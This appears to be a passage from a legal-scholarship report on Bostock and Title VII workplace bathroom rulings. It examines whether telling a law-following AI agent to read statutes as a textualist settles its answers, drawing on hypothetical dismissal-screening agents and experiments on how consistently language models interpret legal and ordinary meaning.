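Title VII has no provision on sport or living facilities, so the argument that defeated B.P.J. does not directly apply to workplace bathrooms. In 2015 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission held in *Lusardi v. Department of the Army* that an employer discriminates by denying a transgender worker the bathroom that matches her gender identity. On 26 February 2026 it voted 2–1 to undo much of that decision (Bloomberg Government, *EEOC Nixes Bathroom Ruling for Transgender Federal Workers*, 2026). The new case, *Selina S. v. Driscoll*, also concerned the Army. *EEOC Backs Sex-Based Bathroom Restrictions for Federal Workers* (Maurer, 2026) describes the complainant as a civilian IT specialist who had asked to use the bathrooms and locker rooms that matched her gender identity.

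The EEOC held that a federal agency may keep single-sex bathrooms and may exclude employees, including transgender employees, from those of the opposite sex. It explained that, without authoritative court precedent, it had turned first to the statute's ordinary meaning. The EEOC's former general counsel saw the decision as another attempt by the Trump administration to limit *Bostock*, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Top Lawyer Jabs at EEOC's 'Vitriolic' Transgender Bias Shift* (2026). A month later the EEOC also held that the government's personnel office could offer less than full insurance coverage for gender transition. The Department of Health and Human Services brought that decision to a federal court's attention in its *Defendants Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2026).

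These rulings bind federal agencies only. CWC's *EEOC Federal Sector Decision Reinterprets Title VII Access* (2026) points out that courts, not the Commission, will set the standard for private employers. The Employer Handbook's *The EEOC Reversed Its Restroom Access Precedent* warns those employers that their workers can still sue under Title VII and state and local law, even if the Commission is unlikely to take up such claims.

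Suppose an employer tells all staff to use the bathroom for their sex at birth, and a transgender woman objects. Under Gorsuch's test, sex is a but-for cause of her exclusion from the women's bathroom, because the employer would have let her use it if her sex at birth had been female. But the same is true of any man the employer keeps out of the women's bathroom, and if but-for causation alone were enough, every single-sex bathroom would be unlawful.

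The rest depends on "discriminate", and on the words "similarly situated", which Gorsuch used in defining it but did not explain. Mondaq's *Access Denied* summarises the Commission's answer as being that Title VII requires equal treatment and that men and women are not similarly situated when it comes to intimate spaces. That is a possible application of Gorsuch's definition, but the employee can also rely on his opinion. He rejected the defence that an employer treats men and women equally as groups, so providing a bathroom for each sex isn't enough. She can argue that she, as an individual, is treated worse than a woman whose sex at birth was female. The employer will reply that the two are not similarly situated, because their sexes differ and sex matters for bathrooms, and the but-for test does not resolve that disagreement.

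Kavanaugh's test depends on what people ordinarily mean by discriminating because of sex. Most people would probably not say that a door marked "Women" discriminates against men, which favours the employer. They might agree less on whether sending a transgender woman to the men's bathroom treats her worse because of her sex, and the survey experiments on *Bostock* suggest that the wording of the question would affect their answers.

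His other kind of evidence, the wording of other statutes, could support either side here. Title IX expressly lets schools keep separate living facilities for each sex, and Gorsuch took this as a sign that separation by sex is not always discrimination. But Kavanaugh himself argued in *Bostock* that Congress names a thing when it means to address it. A lawyer could use that argument to conclude that Title VII, which has no such provision, gives employers no such permission.

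Comparing sex with race makes the ordinary-meaning answer even harder to defend. An employer with separate bathrooms for black and white staff plainly discriminates, even if the rooms are identical, and the same words of Title VII govern race and sex. A textualist who allows separation by sex but not by race has to say that people of different races are similarly situated with respect to bathrooms and people of different sexes are not. Nearly everyone agrees, but they rely on a judgement about privacy and history that doesn't come from dictionary definitions or grammar.

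Gorsuch also counted dress codes among the policies that the Court had not addressed, but the line between firing and other policies is less firm than he suggested. An employer might require skirts for women and trousers for men, and then fire a woman who refuses to wear a skirt. Under Gorsuch's 2026 footnote on stereotypes, her sex would be one reason for the firing. The same difficulty arises if an employer fires someone for using the wrong bathroom.

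### What remains of *Bostock*

Lower courts still apply the decision, sometimes well beyond firing. A Florida law restricted the titles and pronouns that two transgender teachers could use for themselves in class. On 13 August 2025 a federal trial judge, Mark Walker, held that *Bostock* bars the state from enforcing the law against them. According to Bloomberg Tax's *Florida's Pronoun Ban Violates High Court Holding, Judge Rules* (2025), he found that the law "intentionally penalizes" conduct inherent to being transgender. The state could have described the law as requiring every teacher to use the pronouns of his or her sex, which is how the Commission described bathroom rules six months later.

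In *B.P.J.*, Justices Gorsuch, Sotomayor, Kagan and Jackson relied on *Bostock*'s reasoning. Kavanaugh stated *Bostock*'s holding without criticism, and Thomas, who had attacked the decision in *Skrmetti*, did not mention it in his concurrence. No justice proposed overruling it.

*Bostock*'s reputation as a model of textualism is worse, at least among conservative lawyers. On 4 March 2026 the Florida Supreme Court heard argument on the word "enterprise" in the state's law against organised crime and whether the law reaches a person acting alone. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The First Question From The Florida Supreme Court's Newest Member* (2026) transcribes an exchange in which Justice Adam Tanenbaum told Jason Muehlhoff, the deputy solicitor general, that the state's brief resembled Gorsuch's approach in *Bostock*, "ignoring the context in which the statute was enacted". Tanenbaum asked whether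 the state's position was closer to Gorsuch's or to Alito's. Muehlhoff said it was certainly not Gorsuch's, and placed it with Alito and Kavanaugh.

The post describes this as a judge asking a lawyer to disavow a Supreme Court precedent on how to read statutes, though Tanenbaum did not use the word "disavow." It also claims that no conservative would now defend *Bostock* as textualism, but less than four months later, in *B.P.J.*, Gorsuch defended the opinion. The precedent did not bind the Florida court, whose case concerned a state law.

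Judge Tanenbaum later returned to the point. He thought the state was reading the definition of "enterprise" with "blinders on" and ignoring what lawmakers in the 1970s had been trying to stop. Muehlhoff answered that broad statements of purpose must yield to clear text. "That's what Gorsuch said too," Tanenbaum replied. Muehlhoff then called Gorsuch "wildly incorrect", but only "because of the specific text of the statute". Muehlhoff had sided with Alito on method, but when the judge pressed him, he used Gorsuch's method to defend his case.

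## Whether telling an AI agent to be a textualist settles its answers

A lawyer can change interpretive method from one answer to the next, as Muehlhoff did in Florida. An AI agent, a system that takes actions for a user or organisation, may act on its reading of a statute before anyone questions it. Some legal scholars want developers to build agents that refuse to break the law, and a developer might tell such an agent to read statutes as a textualist would. *Bostock* gives reason to doubt that this instruction is enough.

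### Agents that refuse unlawful orders

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) consider agents that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer. They argue that in high-stakes settings, especially in government, developers should design these agents to comply rigorously with a broad set of laws, such as core constitutional and criminal law. An agent would stay loyal to the person or body it works for, but it would refuse illegal orders and would not use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. The paper calls an agent without these limits an "AI henchman".

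O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, worry mainly about a government staffed by AI agents that would obey unlawful orders. A human official may refuse such an order out of conscience or fear of prison, but they argue that an agent built only to do what its principal intends would by default have neither motive. Later lawsuits are also a weak check, because immunity rules often protect governments.

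Earlier scholars mostly imagined programmers translating a few legal rules into code, which meant the programmers interpreted the law before the system ran. O'Keefe and his co-authors think this picture is out of date, since current systems can already read laws in ordinary language with some reliability. They would have the agent work from the statutes themselves, so the agent would have to interpret them. They think it should sometimes ask a lawyer, but an agent that asked every time would be much less useful.

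So somebody has to decide how the agent interprets the law. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on using law to guide AI systems, lists interpretive method among the decisions a designer must make, along with the choice of jurisdiction and of which laws to follow. Its options include textualism, originalism and purposivism. Participants at the 2025 workshop in Cambridge also raised the question of whether a law-following AI should be "a textualist or a purposivist". Neither group of scholars claims that picking one of these methods completes the decision, though a designer could easily conclude that it does.

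O'Keefe and his co-authors do not include Title VII among the laws they prioritize, and they leave open which laws an agent should have to follow. Kolt and colleagues do include anti-discrimination law in their examples, so an agent that applies Title VII fits the broader version of the idea.

### The argument in four steps

*AI and Constitutional Interpretation* (Coan and Surden, 2025) comes closest to making the argument against relying on a named method. Coan and Surden asked two older language models, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, whether the governor of Colorado could stay in someone's house uninvited under the Third Amendment, which restricts the quartering of soldiers in private homes. One model applied the literal meaning of "soldier" and the other did not, and they reached opposite conclusions, each in a confident, well-reasoned answer. Coan and Surden traced the split to "choice points":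 whether to follow the literal words or the principle behind them, whether to use the original or the present meaning, and how much weight to give practical effects. The models made all of these choices without disclosing them to the user.

That test named no interpretive method, so it does not show that a textualist instruction would have failed. An instruction to apply original public meaning would have settled the choice between past and present meaning, and perhaps the choice about practical effects. But Coan and Surden point out that originalists accept that historical evidence is sometimes unclear, that a text may have been vague from the start, and that applying a clear meaning to new facts can require judgement. In a blog post, *The Law of Conservation of Judgment* (2024), they argued more generally that using AI to decide legal questions moves normative judgement to another stage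 rather than removing the need for it.

The argument, applied to an agent that reads statutes, has three premises and a conclusion. The numbered form and the use of *Bostock* as the example are part of this report's reconstruction.

1. An instruction to follow an interpretive method leaves the agent with further choices about how to follow it.
2. In some cases those choices decide the result.
3. *Bostock* is such a case.
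4. Therefore, in a case like *Bostock*, the instruction alone does not settle the agent's answer.

Eskridge and colleagues defend the first two premises for human judges with their list of twelve choices and their nineteen divided cases. Coan and Surden defend similar premises for language models. The premise about *Bostock* is the most open to dispute. Grove accepts it in substance, since she thinks the justices followed two different textualisms. Koppelman would reject it, as would Berman and Krishnamurthi, because they all think the text gives a definite answer, though Koppelman disagrees with the other two about what that answer is.

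The conclusion doesn't count against textualism in particular, because telling an agent to be a purposivist leaves choices open too. It also doesn't count against building agents to obey the law, since a human official under the same duty has the same difficulty. One good example is enough to support the conclusion, but it can't show how often an agent would face this difficulty.

### Screening dismissals in 2019

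Suppose a company has an agent review every proposed dismissal. The agent takes the manager's stated reason as true and checks it against Title VII, then either clears the dismissal or stops it and sends the file to the company's lawyers. Its only interpretive instruction is to apply the statute's original public meaning. The year is 2019, so the Supreme Court has not yet decided Bostock, and no appeals court whose rulings bind the company has answered the question. Elsewhere in the country, binding precedent could have decided the matter for or against the employee, whatever the agent's interpretive method.

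Four files arrive, each about a proposed dismissal. In the first, a manager wants to dismiss a man because he is married to a man. In the second, another manager wants to dismiss an employee who was hired as a man and has announced that she will work as a woman. In the third, the company wants to dismiss a woman because she has small children, although it keeps fathers of small children. The fourth concerns a man who is always late, and nothing in it suggests that the company tolerates lateness in women.

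Telling an AI agent to be a textualist does not specify how it should make the choices on which the justices differed in Bostock. Three copies of the agent therefore make them differently, one as Gorsuch did, one as Alito did and one as Kavanaugh did.

With Gorsuch's choices, the agent defines the statute's terms one at a time and takes the meaning of "because of" from *Gross* and *Nassar*, which a reader in 2019 could consult. It then changes each employee's sex and predicts what the manager would do. It replaces the married man with a woman married to a man, and the transgender employee with someone whose sex at birth was female and who lives as a woman. It predicts that the manager would object to neither, so it stops both dismissals. It also stops the mother's, because the company would have kept a father, and allows the dismissal for lateness.

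An agent that follows Alito's choices interprets the bill as an average American would have in 1964, given the laws and attitudes of the time. Because it keeps the married man's sexual orientation when it changes his sex, it compares him with a woman married to a woman. The manager would dismiss her too, so the agent allows the man's dismissal and, by the same reasoning, the transgender employee's. It blocks the mother's dismissal because Alito accepted the result in *Phillips*.

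With Kavanaugh's choices, the agent looks for evidence of how people use the whole phrase. It finds that they describe such a man as fired for being gay rather than for being a man, and that statutes and bills list sexual orientation separately from sex. It therefore allows his dismissal, and the transgender employee's for much the same reasons. It probably blocks the mother's, because most people who learned that the company keeps fathers would agree that she lost her job for being a woman.

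| Reason for the proposed dismissal | With Gorsuch's choices | With Alito's choices | With Kavanaugh's choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is married to a man | Stops it | Clears it | Clears it |
| She is transgender | Stops it | Clears it | Clears it |
| She has small children | Stops it | Stops it | Probably stops it |
| He is always late | Clears it | Clears it | Clears it |

All three copies of the agent could truthfully record that they had applied original public meaning, which is a problem for anyone who has to audit them. O'Keefe and colleagues want a way to tell whether an agent is making a good-faith effort to follow a reasonable interpretation or only rationalising. All three copies would pass that test, yet whether two employees kept their jobs would depend on which copy the company had installed.

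The two copies that follow the dissents agree in every row, but each would change its answers in response to different evidence. Survey results like Macleod's, which favoured the employees, could change the answers of the copy with Kavanaugh's choices. They should have little effect on the copy with Alito's choices, because the respondents did not live in 1964. If the employer were a county, that copy would also have to consider the 1972 amendments.

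The choice could also have cost the company money. The Court's 2020 ruling applied to firings from years earlier, so a company that relied on either dissenting copy in 2019 could have faced two claims it was likely to lose.

### If one side simply made a mistake

A textualist may object that judges make mistakes. If either Gorsuch or the dissenters misapplied textualism, then the method had a definite answer, and an agent that applied it correctly would find that answer. On this view, the three columns show only that at least one copy of the agent misapplied the method.

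There may be a right answer, but the conclusion requires only that the agent cannot tell which answer is right. O'Keefe and his co-authors likewise distinguish law that is hard to discern from law that is indeterminate. An instruction to enter the correct figure in a tax return defines success, but it does not help a clerk who has two sets of accounts and no rule for choosing between them.

Koppelman's disagreement with Berman and Krishnamurthi over *Bostock* shows that careful readers with the same materials cannot reliably recognise the correct answer, even if there is one. An instruction to be a textualist adds nothing to those materials. The disagreement does not prove that the law was indeterminate, because people can disagree about a question that has a correct answer, as mathematicians sometimes do about a proof.

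Any mistake may also have been in the choice of comparator, which a correct theory of how to read statutes would not settle.

The agent's next step should depend on whether the law is hard or indeterminate. If a question is hard but has an answer, more evidence or a better lawyer may settle it. If it has no answer, further research is wasted. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), judges who face true ambiguity must make "a fresh choice between open alternatives", guided by social aims. Judges have the authority to make that choice and must defend it in a published opinion that a higher court can usually review. A company's screening software has no such authority, so it should pass the choice to someone who does. But an agent often won't be able to tell whether a question is hard or indeterminate, because in both cases it would find two good arguments and no agreed way to weigh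 them.

In the dismissal files, the agent does not have to know which opinion is right, because Title VII does not require anyone to dismiss gay or transgender employees, and keeping them is lawful under either. A rule to stop a dismissal whenever any reasonable reading forbids it would have kept the company out of legal trouble in 2019 without the agent having to choose between versions of textualism. But the developer has to add this rule of caution, and it works only where one course of action is lawful on every reasonable reading. An agent in a benefits office that refuses a doubtful application may break the law by refusing. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open how much legal risk an agent may take, though they doubt that the answer is none.

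### Making the instruction longer

A developer who sees the table can write a better instruction. It might tell the agent to define each term separately, to treat "because of" as but-for causation and, when it imagines an employee as the other sex, to hold fixed the sex of the people the employee is attracted to. With those additions, the agent will stop the gay man's dismissal every time. Some experimental evidence supports the general idea. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) found that clearer rules and added interpretive constraints made a panel of model interpreters agree more often.

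The objection is therefore right that somebody can settle the answer in advance. But the sentence about attraction decides *Bostock*, and it does not follow from textualism. A developer who wrote it in 2019 would have answered the question that was about to divide the Supreme Court. The judgement has moved from the agent to the person who writes its instructions, as Coan and Surden say it must.

This may well be an improvement, because employees, courts and critics can read and dispute a written choice if the developer publishes it. Kolt and colleagues argue that outsiders should be able to see legal design decisions of this kind.

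It is harder to write instructions for questions that nobody has raised yet. In 2019 a developer could have learned of the comparator dispute from *Hively* and *Zarda*. Fewer would have thought of Dana, the bisexual man whose employer objects to bisexual people. The longer instruction would lead the agent to find Dana's dismissal lawful, because the comparator would be a bisexual woman, whom the employer would also dismiss. A developer who added the sentence to protect gay employees would probably not have wanted that result. The developer can add another sentence for Dana, but specific instructions settle only the cases their writer had in mind. A general instruction also covers new cases, but it leaves open the choices that decide them.

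### Most dismissals are easy

Most of the agent's work would resemble the file about lateness. Coan and Surden say that constitutional questions in federal trial courts generally have clear or fairly clear answers, on which most judges using any mainstream approach would agree. They say the same of many questions that never reach a court. They think an interpretation machine is more plausible for these questions than for those at the Supreme Court. Employment questions probably also tend to have clear or fairly clear answers.

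The instruction also narrows the answers in harder cases. An agent that has to apply original public meaning may not block a firing because attitudes have changed since 1964, as Posner would have allowed, or approve one because the company wants it to.

These are benefits, but agreement on easy questions is not evidence for the textualist instruction, because an agent told to be a purposivist would also reach the answer that judges of every mainstream school share. The instruction makes a difference in the cases between the easy ones and *Bostock*, where textualists agree with one another but not with their rivals. *Yeskey*, the case about state prisons, may be one of these.

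Unanimous Supreme Court rulings are weaker evidence than they seem, because justices can agree on a result and disagree about how to reach it. In *Wooden v. United States* (2022), all nine held that a man who burgled several storage units in one night had done so on one "occasion" under a sentencing law. Barrett and Thomas objected to the use of legislative history. Gorsuch would have relied on the rule of lenity, by which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, while Kavanaugh wrote separately to argue that the rule should play little role. Agents modelled on these justices would have given the same output in *Wooden* but might give different ones in the next sentencing case. The Court also picks many of its cases because lower courts have disagreed, so its record does not show how often a company's agent would meet a hard question.

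An unusual question can still affect many people when many companies use the same agent. A manager who misread Title VII in 1990 affected the people in one office. If thousands of employers had used the same screening agent in 2019, one unstated choice about comparators would have decided the outcome for every gay employee whose manager objected to their being gay.

### Following the courts instead

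Since the Supreme Court ruled in June 2020, the three copies should agree about the gay man and the transgender woman, but only if they are also instructed to obey the Court. If they were told only to apply original public meaning, the copies that follow the dissents would still find both dismissals lawful. Precedent settles these two cases for agents of any interpretive school.

Telling an agent to be a textualist settles less in the bathroom and dress-code disputes that *Bostock* left open. An agent that looks to the decision for guidance in those disputes must also interpret it, and in 2026 the justices disagreed about what *Bostock* implies for Title IX.

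O'Keefe and his co-authors consider a more general version of this idea, in which the agent acts on its prediction of how a court would decide. They find it more appealing than letting the agent rely on its own legal judgement, which might lead it to radically unorthodox conclusions and make the legal order less stable. Federal judges do something similar when state law is unclear and they must predict how the state's highest court would rule. The agent must not base its predictions on bribing a judge or hiding evidence. Some rules that bind the executive branch are also unlikely ever to come before a court, which leaves the agent no ruling to predict.

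In 2019, an agent that answered by predicting a court's ruling would have had to know which court to predict. The appeals courts were divided, and the Supreme Court had agreed to hear the cases but had not ruled. The agent could still have given the company's lawyers a useful estimate of the probability that the dismissals were unlawful. But such an agent is no longer a textualist, because it would follow purposivist judges just as readily.

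### One model in place of nine justices

A company would run one model, whereas nine justices can disagree with one another. If that model always gave the same answer, someone might say that the instruction to be a textualist had settled the question in practice. Experiments would be needed to find out whether models are that consistent, but suppose this one is.

Each copy of the agent in the 2019 example is perfectly consistent, yet the copies disagree with each other. If a single model is consistent, something has settled the choices the instruction left open, presumably its training or the wording of its prompt. Its consistency is not evidence that those choices are correct or that anyone decided how the model should make them.

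Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, describe what people may lose when a language model settles on one of an expression's several legitimate meanings. This "ambiguity collapse" bypasses the debate through which people normally work out such meanings. They accept that a model often has to choose in order to be useful, and that people and institutions do the same. They see three differences: many people consult the same system, users tend to treat its output as the final answer, and there is usually no identifiable author whose reasons they can challenge or appeal.

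The losing readings in *Bostock* are in print in two long dissents, and lawyers and judges still argue from them. A screening agent that clears a dismissal leaves no record of the reading it rejected unless its developer makes it write one. For example, the developer could have the agent report that it cleared a file on one reading of "because of sex" and would have stopped it on another. When Coan and Surden asked their two models for several perspectives on the Third Amendment question instead of a verdict, both models supplied them.

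Uniform answers also concentrate power. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a single trial judge could one day change the interpretation that every law-following agent applies. Judges would face more pressure, and one judge's unusual legal philosophy could spread across the country at once. They suggest that a panel of trial judges, drawn at random from different regions, hear such disputes first. A developer who leaves the choice of comparator to a model's training has similar power over every employer that uses the model, but a judge has to publish the ruling, and the losing party can appeal.

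## How language models perform when asked for ordinary meaning

The example of the dismissal files assumed that each copy of the agent was consistent. Researchers have begun to test whether real language models are consistent, partly in response to a federal judge who asked chatbots about ordinary meaning in 2024.

### Judge Newsom's two questions

*Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.* (2024) raised the question of whether a contractor's insurance for "landscaping" covered an injury on an in-ground trampoline he had installed. Judge Kevin Newsom of the Eleventh Circuit, the appeals court that ruled against Bostock, wrote in a concurring opinion that he had asked ChatGPT, "What is the ordinary meaning of 'landscaping'?" *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (Corbo, 2026) reproduces the reply, which defined landscaping as altering the visible features of an area of land "for aesthetic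 or practical purposes", for example by planting trees or installing paths, fences and water features.

This definition of "landscaping" has the same limits as a dictionary entry. A trampoline sunk into a lawn alters the lawn's visible features, but it is not much like a path or a pond, so the judge still has to decide whether the definition covers it. Macleod's surveys on *Bostock* avoided this problem by asking people whether a phrase fitted a particular case, and most later experiments on models do the same.

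Newsom consulted a model mainly because it learns from a large and varied body of text, including "gossip rags and comment threads", which he thought let it predict how ordinary people use words. He also complained that judges rarely explain why they chose one dictionary definition over another, and recommended that judges who consult a chatbot publish the questions and answers. Surveys could supply similar evidence, but courts lack the time and money to run them regularly.

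He also warned that models sometimes invent things and that their training data includes little from people who seldom write online. When he asked about "toboggan", which in some regions means a knitted cap, ChatGPT described only the sled. Lawyers might also try different questions until one produces the answer they want. His conclusion on whether models might help interpret legal texts was "a pretty firm 'maybe'", as quoted in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026).

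Later in 2024, in *United States v. Deleon*, Newsom asked language models about "physically restrained" because the case depended on whether the phrase covers someone held in place by the threat of a gun. By then he described models as an auxiliary source to use alongside dictionaries.

His argument treats a model as a record of how people use words, which is the kind of evidence Kavanaugh relied on in *Bostock*. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) doubt that a model is such a record. They think a model's answer about meaning is more likely to imitate what people say about language in dictionaries, textbooks and online discussions than to summarise how people use it. The difference could be large for "because of sex", since few people use the phrase in conversation but lawyers and journalists have written a great deal about what it means, much of it after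 the Supreme Court ruled.

In *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein object to asking language models for ordinary meaning. Purushothama and colleagues summarise their objections as two: a model may give different answers on different occasions, and even a stable answer may not measure what people understand. Experiments can test each objection separately.

### Nine wordings of one question

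Purushothama and colleagues tested fifteen language models on 138 invented insurance claims from a 2023 survey, in which more than 1,300 American native speakers of English had judged whether the policy covered each claim. Fourteen were open-weight models, which anyone can download, ranging from OpenAI's old GPT-2 to a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama. The fifteenth was the June 2023 version of GPT-4.

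Each model received every claim in nine wordings. One asked whether the policyholder was covered, "yes or no", and another changed this to "no or yes". Others asked whether the policyholder was not covered, whether the model agreed with a statement, or which of two lettered options was right. The facts and the policy stayed the same, so a model that read the policy consistently should have given the same verdict all nine times.

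Only nine of 2,070 combinations of model and claim produced the same verdict in all nine wordings, and five of those nine came from GPT-4. With the plain yes-or-no wording, three small models each gave the same verdict on all 138 claims. The larger models' verdicts varied more across claims but changed easily with the wording. Asking the 70-billion-parameter Llama whether it agreed that a claim was *not* covered, instead of whether it agreed that the claim was covered, changed the share of claims it judged covered by more than 40 percentage points.

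The test is harsh, and the researchers acknowledge that a question like "Do you disagree with the statement that Belinda is not covered?" is hard for people too. The people in the 2023 survey answered only one wording, so nobody knows how many would have stayed consistent through all nine. After the researchers dropped the four wordings that most often produced a different verdict from the rest, GPT-4 gave the same verdict on all five remaining wordings for 92 of the 138 claims. It still changed its verdict on the other 46, which is a lot for a tool that a judge might consult only once.

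Purushothama and colleagues also compared the models' answers with people's. The best match came from GPT-4 with the plain yes-or-no question. With the most favourable cut-off for turning its probabilities into verdicts, it matched the majority on 83 per cent of claims, while always answering "covered" would have matched on 61 per cent. In one claim, a sculptor fills her bathtub with paint, the tub cracks and the paint ruins her walls. Her policy covers a sudden "flow of water from an internal source". GPT-4's probabilities strongly favoured cover, but only 17 per cent of people thought the claim was covered.

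The comparison is not quite fair to GPT-4 here, because it was instructed to consider only how ordinary speakers understand "internal source", and a bathtub is an internal source. The people received no such instruction, and many of them may have said no because paint is not water.

There are other reasons not to generalise from these numbers. The survey data were public before most of the models' training ended, so some models may have seen the answers. Insurance policies are also much narrower texts than Title VII. Most of the models had little training beyond reading text and learning to follow instructions, because the researchers wanted to test the claim that a large quantity of text is enough.

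Eric Martínez interprets a similar figure more favourably. In his study, which Purushothama and colleagues discuss, GPT-4 agreed with most laypeople on 78 per cent of questions from decided American cases. He concluded that under controlled conditions models track the lay consensus at least as well as courts do, because judges also disagreed with laypeople. Purushothama and colleagues answer that a judge should hesitate to use a system that is wrong a fifth of the time and gives no sign of when. Both can be right, because even if a model is as good a guide to lay opinion as a judge, its answer could still be a poor reason to overrule a judge.

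### Newer models

In a 2026 follow-up to *Prompting from the bench*, Petersen and two colleagues collected new human judgments on similar claims and tested OpenAI's GPT-5. When GPT-5 worked through intermediate steps before answering, changes in wording affected it relatively little, but its answers still did not match people's well. *Speaking of Language* (2026) likewise reports that the best commercial models are less sensitive to a question's framing than small models but can still give an implausible answer when they have to choose yes or no.

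*Generative Gap Filling* (2026) argues that agreement among language models is good news for anyone who wants to use them in law. It reports that models from different companies, with different settings and prompts, disagreed with one another much less than people did. It also cites an experiment in which the answers of GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were 19.7 to 24.1 percentage points from the average human answer. It calculates that a typical individual was 21 to 23 points from that average.

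So asking one of these models was about as informative as asking one person chosen at random. That is an achievement for a model, but a textualist wants to know how readers in general understand Title VII, and one person's answer can't establish that. Asking all three models would help less than asking three people, because the models agree with one another more than people do and so probably share some errors.

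More reasoning does not reliably produce better readings. *When Reasoning Becomes Overthinking* found that models got worse at a legal classification task as they reasoned for longer, because they stretched ambiguous legal terms too far. GPT-4.1, which does not reason in this way, scored 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect and beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Too Fast, Too Shallow* (2026) tested nineteen models on constitutional reasoning in some 196,000 evaluations. The models labelled fewer than 70 per cent correctly, and logically irrelevant features of the reasoning heavily influenced their answers.

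Patel and colleagues tested a related question, what the law should count as reasonable. They asked 500 people and 26 models from six companies for 25 numbers, such as how many minutes a typical police traffic stop should take and how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. Each model answered every question twenty times. The models' numbers mostly fell within the human range but clustered more tightly than people's did. Sometimes a model gave what was in effect a fixed rule where people's answers varied. The models also favoured the government and companies more than people did, and their answers were closest to those of white, male, older and more educated respondents.

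Those were requests for a bare number with almost no context, so they are weak evidence of how a model would reason through a dismissal. But a company's screening agent would be applying an employment law written to protect people against companies. If the same lean appeared there, the agent could err in the employer's favour every time, and repeating the question would not reveal the error.

### Five models applying one rule

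In the experiments described so far, researchers asked models what words mean to other people. He et al. asked models to apply a written rule themselves, and then told them how to read it. This is closer to the job of an agent that has been instructed how to interpret its rules.

One study took 56 rules from the "constitution" that the AI company Anthropic published in 2023 to guide its model Claude, and rephrased each as a requirement for a chatbot's response. Five open-weight models (two Qwen models from Alibaba, two Gemma models from Google and one Llama model) judged whether responses in real conversations complied. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. One of the two rules that produced the most disagreement required a response to "clearly recognize" a right to equality and to protection against discrimination. The five models failed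 to agree on it in more than 85 per cent of conversations.

Part of that disagreement probably comes from the conversations rather than from interpretive method. They were ordinary chatbot exchanges, and many must have had nothing to do with equality. One model could classify a reply about a spreadsheet as breaking the rule because it never mentions equality, while another could classify the rule as irrelevant. Title VII raises this problem less often because it applies only to employment decisions.

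He and colleagues then had the models apply the five most disputed rules to 5,000 conversations, using one of twelve interpretive strategies. A "Narrow" strategy represented textualism, a "Broad" one represented purposivism, and the other ten came from canons of construction. They measured disagreement by entropy. If a fraction *p* of the models judge that a response complies, the entropy in bits is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*). It is 0 when all five models agree, about 0.72 when they split four to one, and about 0.97 when they split three to two.

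Giving the models no interpretive strategy produced the highest or nearly the highest disagreement for all five rules. Instructions about method therefore had an effect, but it depended on the rule. Many strategies reduced disagreement about a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, while only a few did so for a rule about acting solely for humanity's benefit. He and colleagues do not claim that an instruction such as textualism would make all interpreters behave alike.

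Allowing fewer strategies can increase disagreement, contrary to their reasoning that disagreement can only fall or stay the same. Suppose eleven of twelve strategies permit an act and one forbids it, for an entropy of about 0.41. If a designer then excludes ten of the eleven permissive strategies, the remaining two split evenly and the entropy rises to 1. Likewise, requiring all judges to be textualists could leave a court more divided if the textualists are the ones who disagree.

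The experiment also equates textualism with narrow reading, but the two differed in *Bostock*, where Gorsuch's textualism gave Title VII a wider reach than Alito's did. A model that follows the "Narrow" instruction would probably find the dismissal of a gay employee lawful, but its answer would show only that it had read narrowly. The experiment cannot show whether a model told to be a textualist would follow Gorsuch or Alito.

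Without instructions on how to interpret the rules, all five models leaned towards the broad reading on average, but for some rules, including one against racism and sexism, most leaned towards the narrow one. So if a developer doesn't specify an interpretive method, a model will still favor one reading, and which one depends on the rule.

Rewriting the rules worked better than prescribing a method. He and colleagues had a small model propose new wordings until a larger model gave nearly the same verdict under all twelve strategies. The entropy for five rules fell from between 0.27 and 0.41 to below 0.10. One original rule required responses to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. The revision prohibited responses that "promote or condone" them. Most of the seven people who compared the versions saw no substantial change of meaning, but a reply about gardening arguably violates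 the original rule and clearly satisfies the revision.

The models agreed more because the revised rule required less. He and colleagues concede that consistent verdicts may not match what the rule's author wanted. The same could happen if a developer rewrote "because of sex" to name a comparator.

### When one answer hides the others

The ambiguity collapse that Gur-Arieh and colleagues warn of can affect both ambiguous and vague terms. An ambiguous term has several separate meanings, as "harmful" can refer to physical or emotional harm, while a vague term, like "tall", has a single meaning with unclear boundaries. The comparator dispute in *Bostock* is closer to ambiguity, because the two comparators are distinct and a judge cannot adopt something halfway between them.

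Two of the risks they describe bear directly on a screening agent. One is "epistemic narrowing", in which a user never learns that other reasonable readings exist. The other is "normative smuggling", in which a model's own criteria replace the user's and the result looks neutral. In one of their examples, an Iowa school district used ChatGPT in 2023 to screen its library catalogue, instead of reviewing each book by hand, under a state law against books that depict "sex acts". Someone had to decide how explicit a passage must be to depict a sex act, and a list of titles does not show what standard was applied. They also object that judges who ask a chatbot for ordinary meaning give a system with no democratic pedigree a part in interpreting the law.

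These are arguments supported by examples, and the experimental evidence is more mixed. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) offered models two opposed answers and a third option, "Unknown/Hard to Say". Every model chose the third option more often when three human annotators had split two to one than when they had agreed, and more often still when all three had answered differently. For most models, the most common mismatch with an individual annotator was that the annotator took a side and the model did not. The models' answers therefore reflected the difficulty of the questions, and if anything the models were more hesitant than the annotators.

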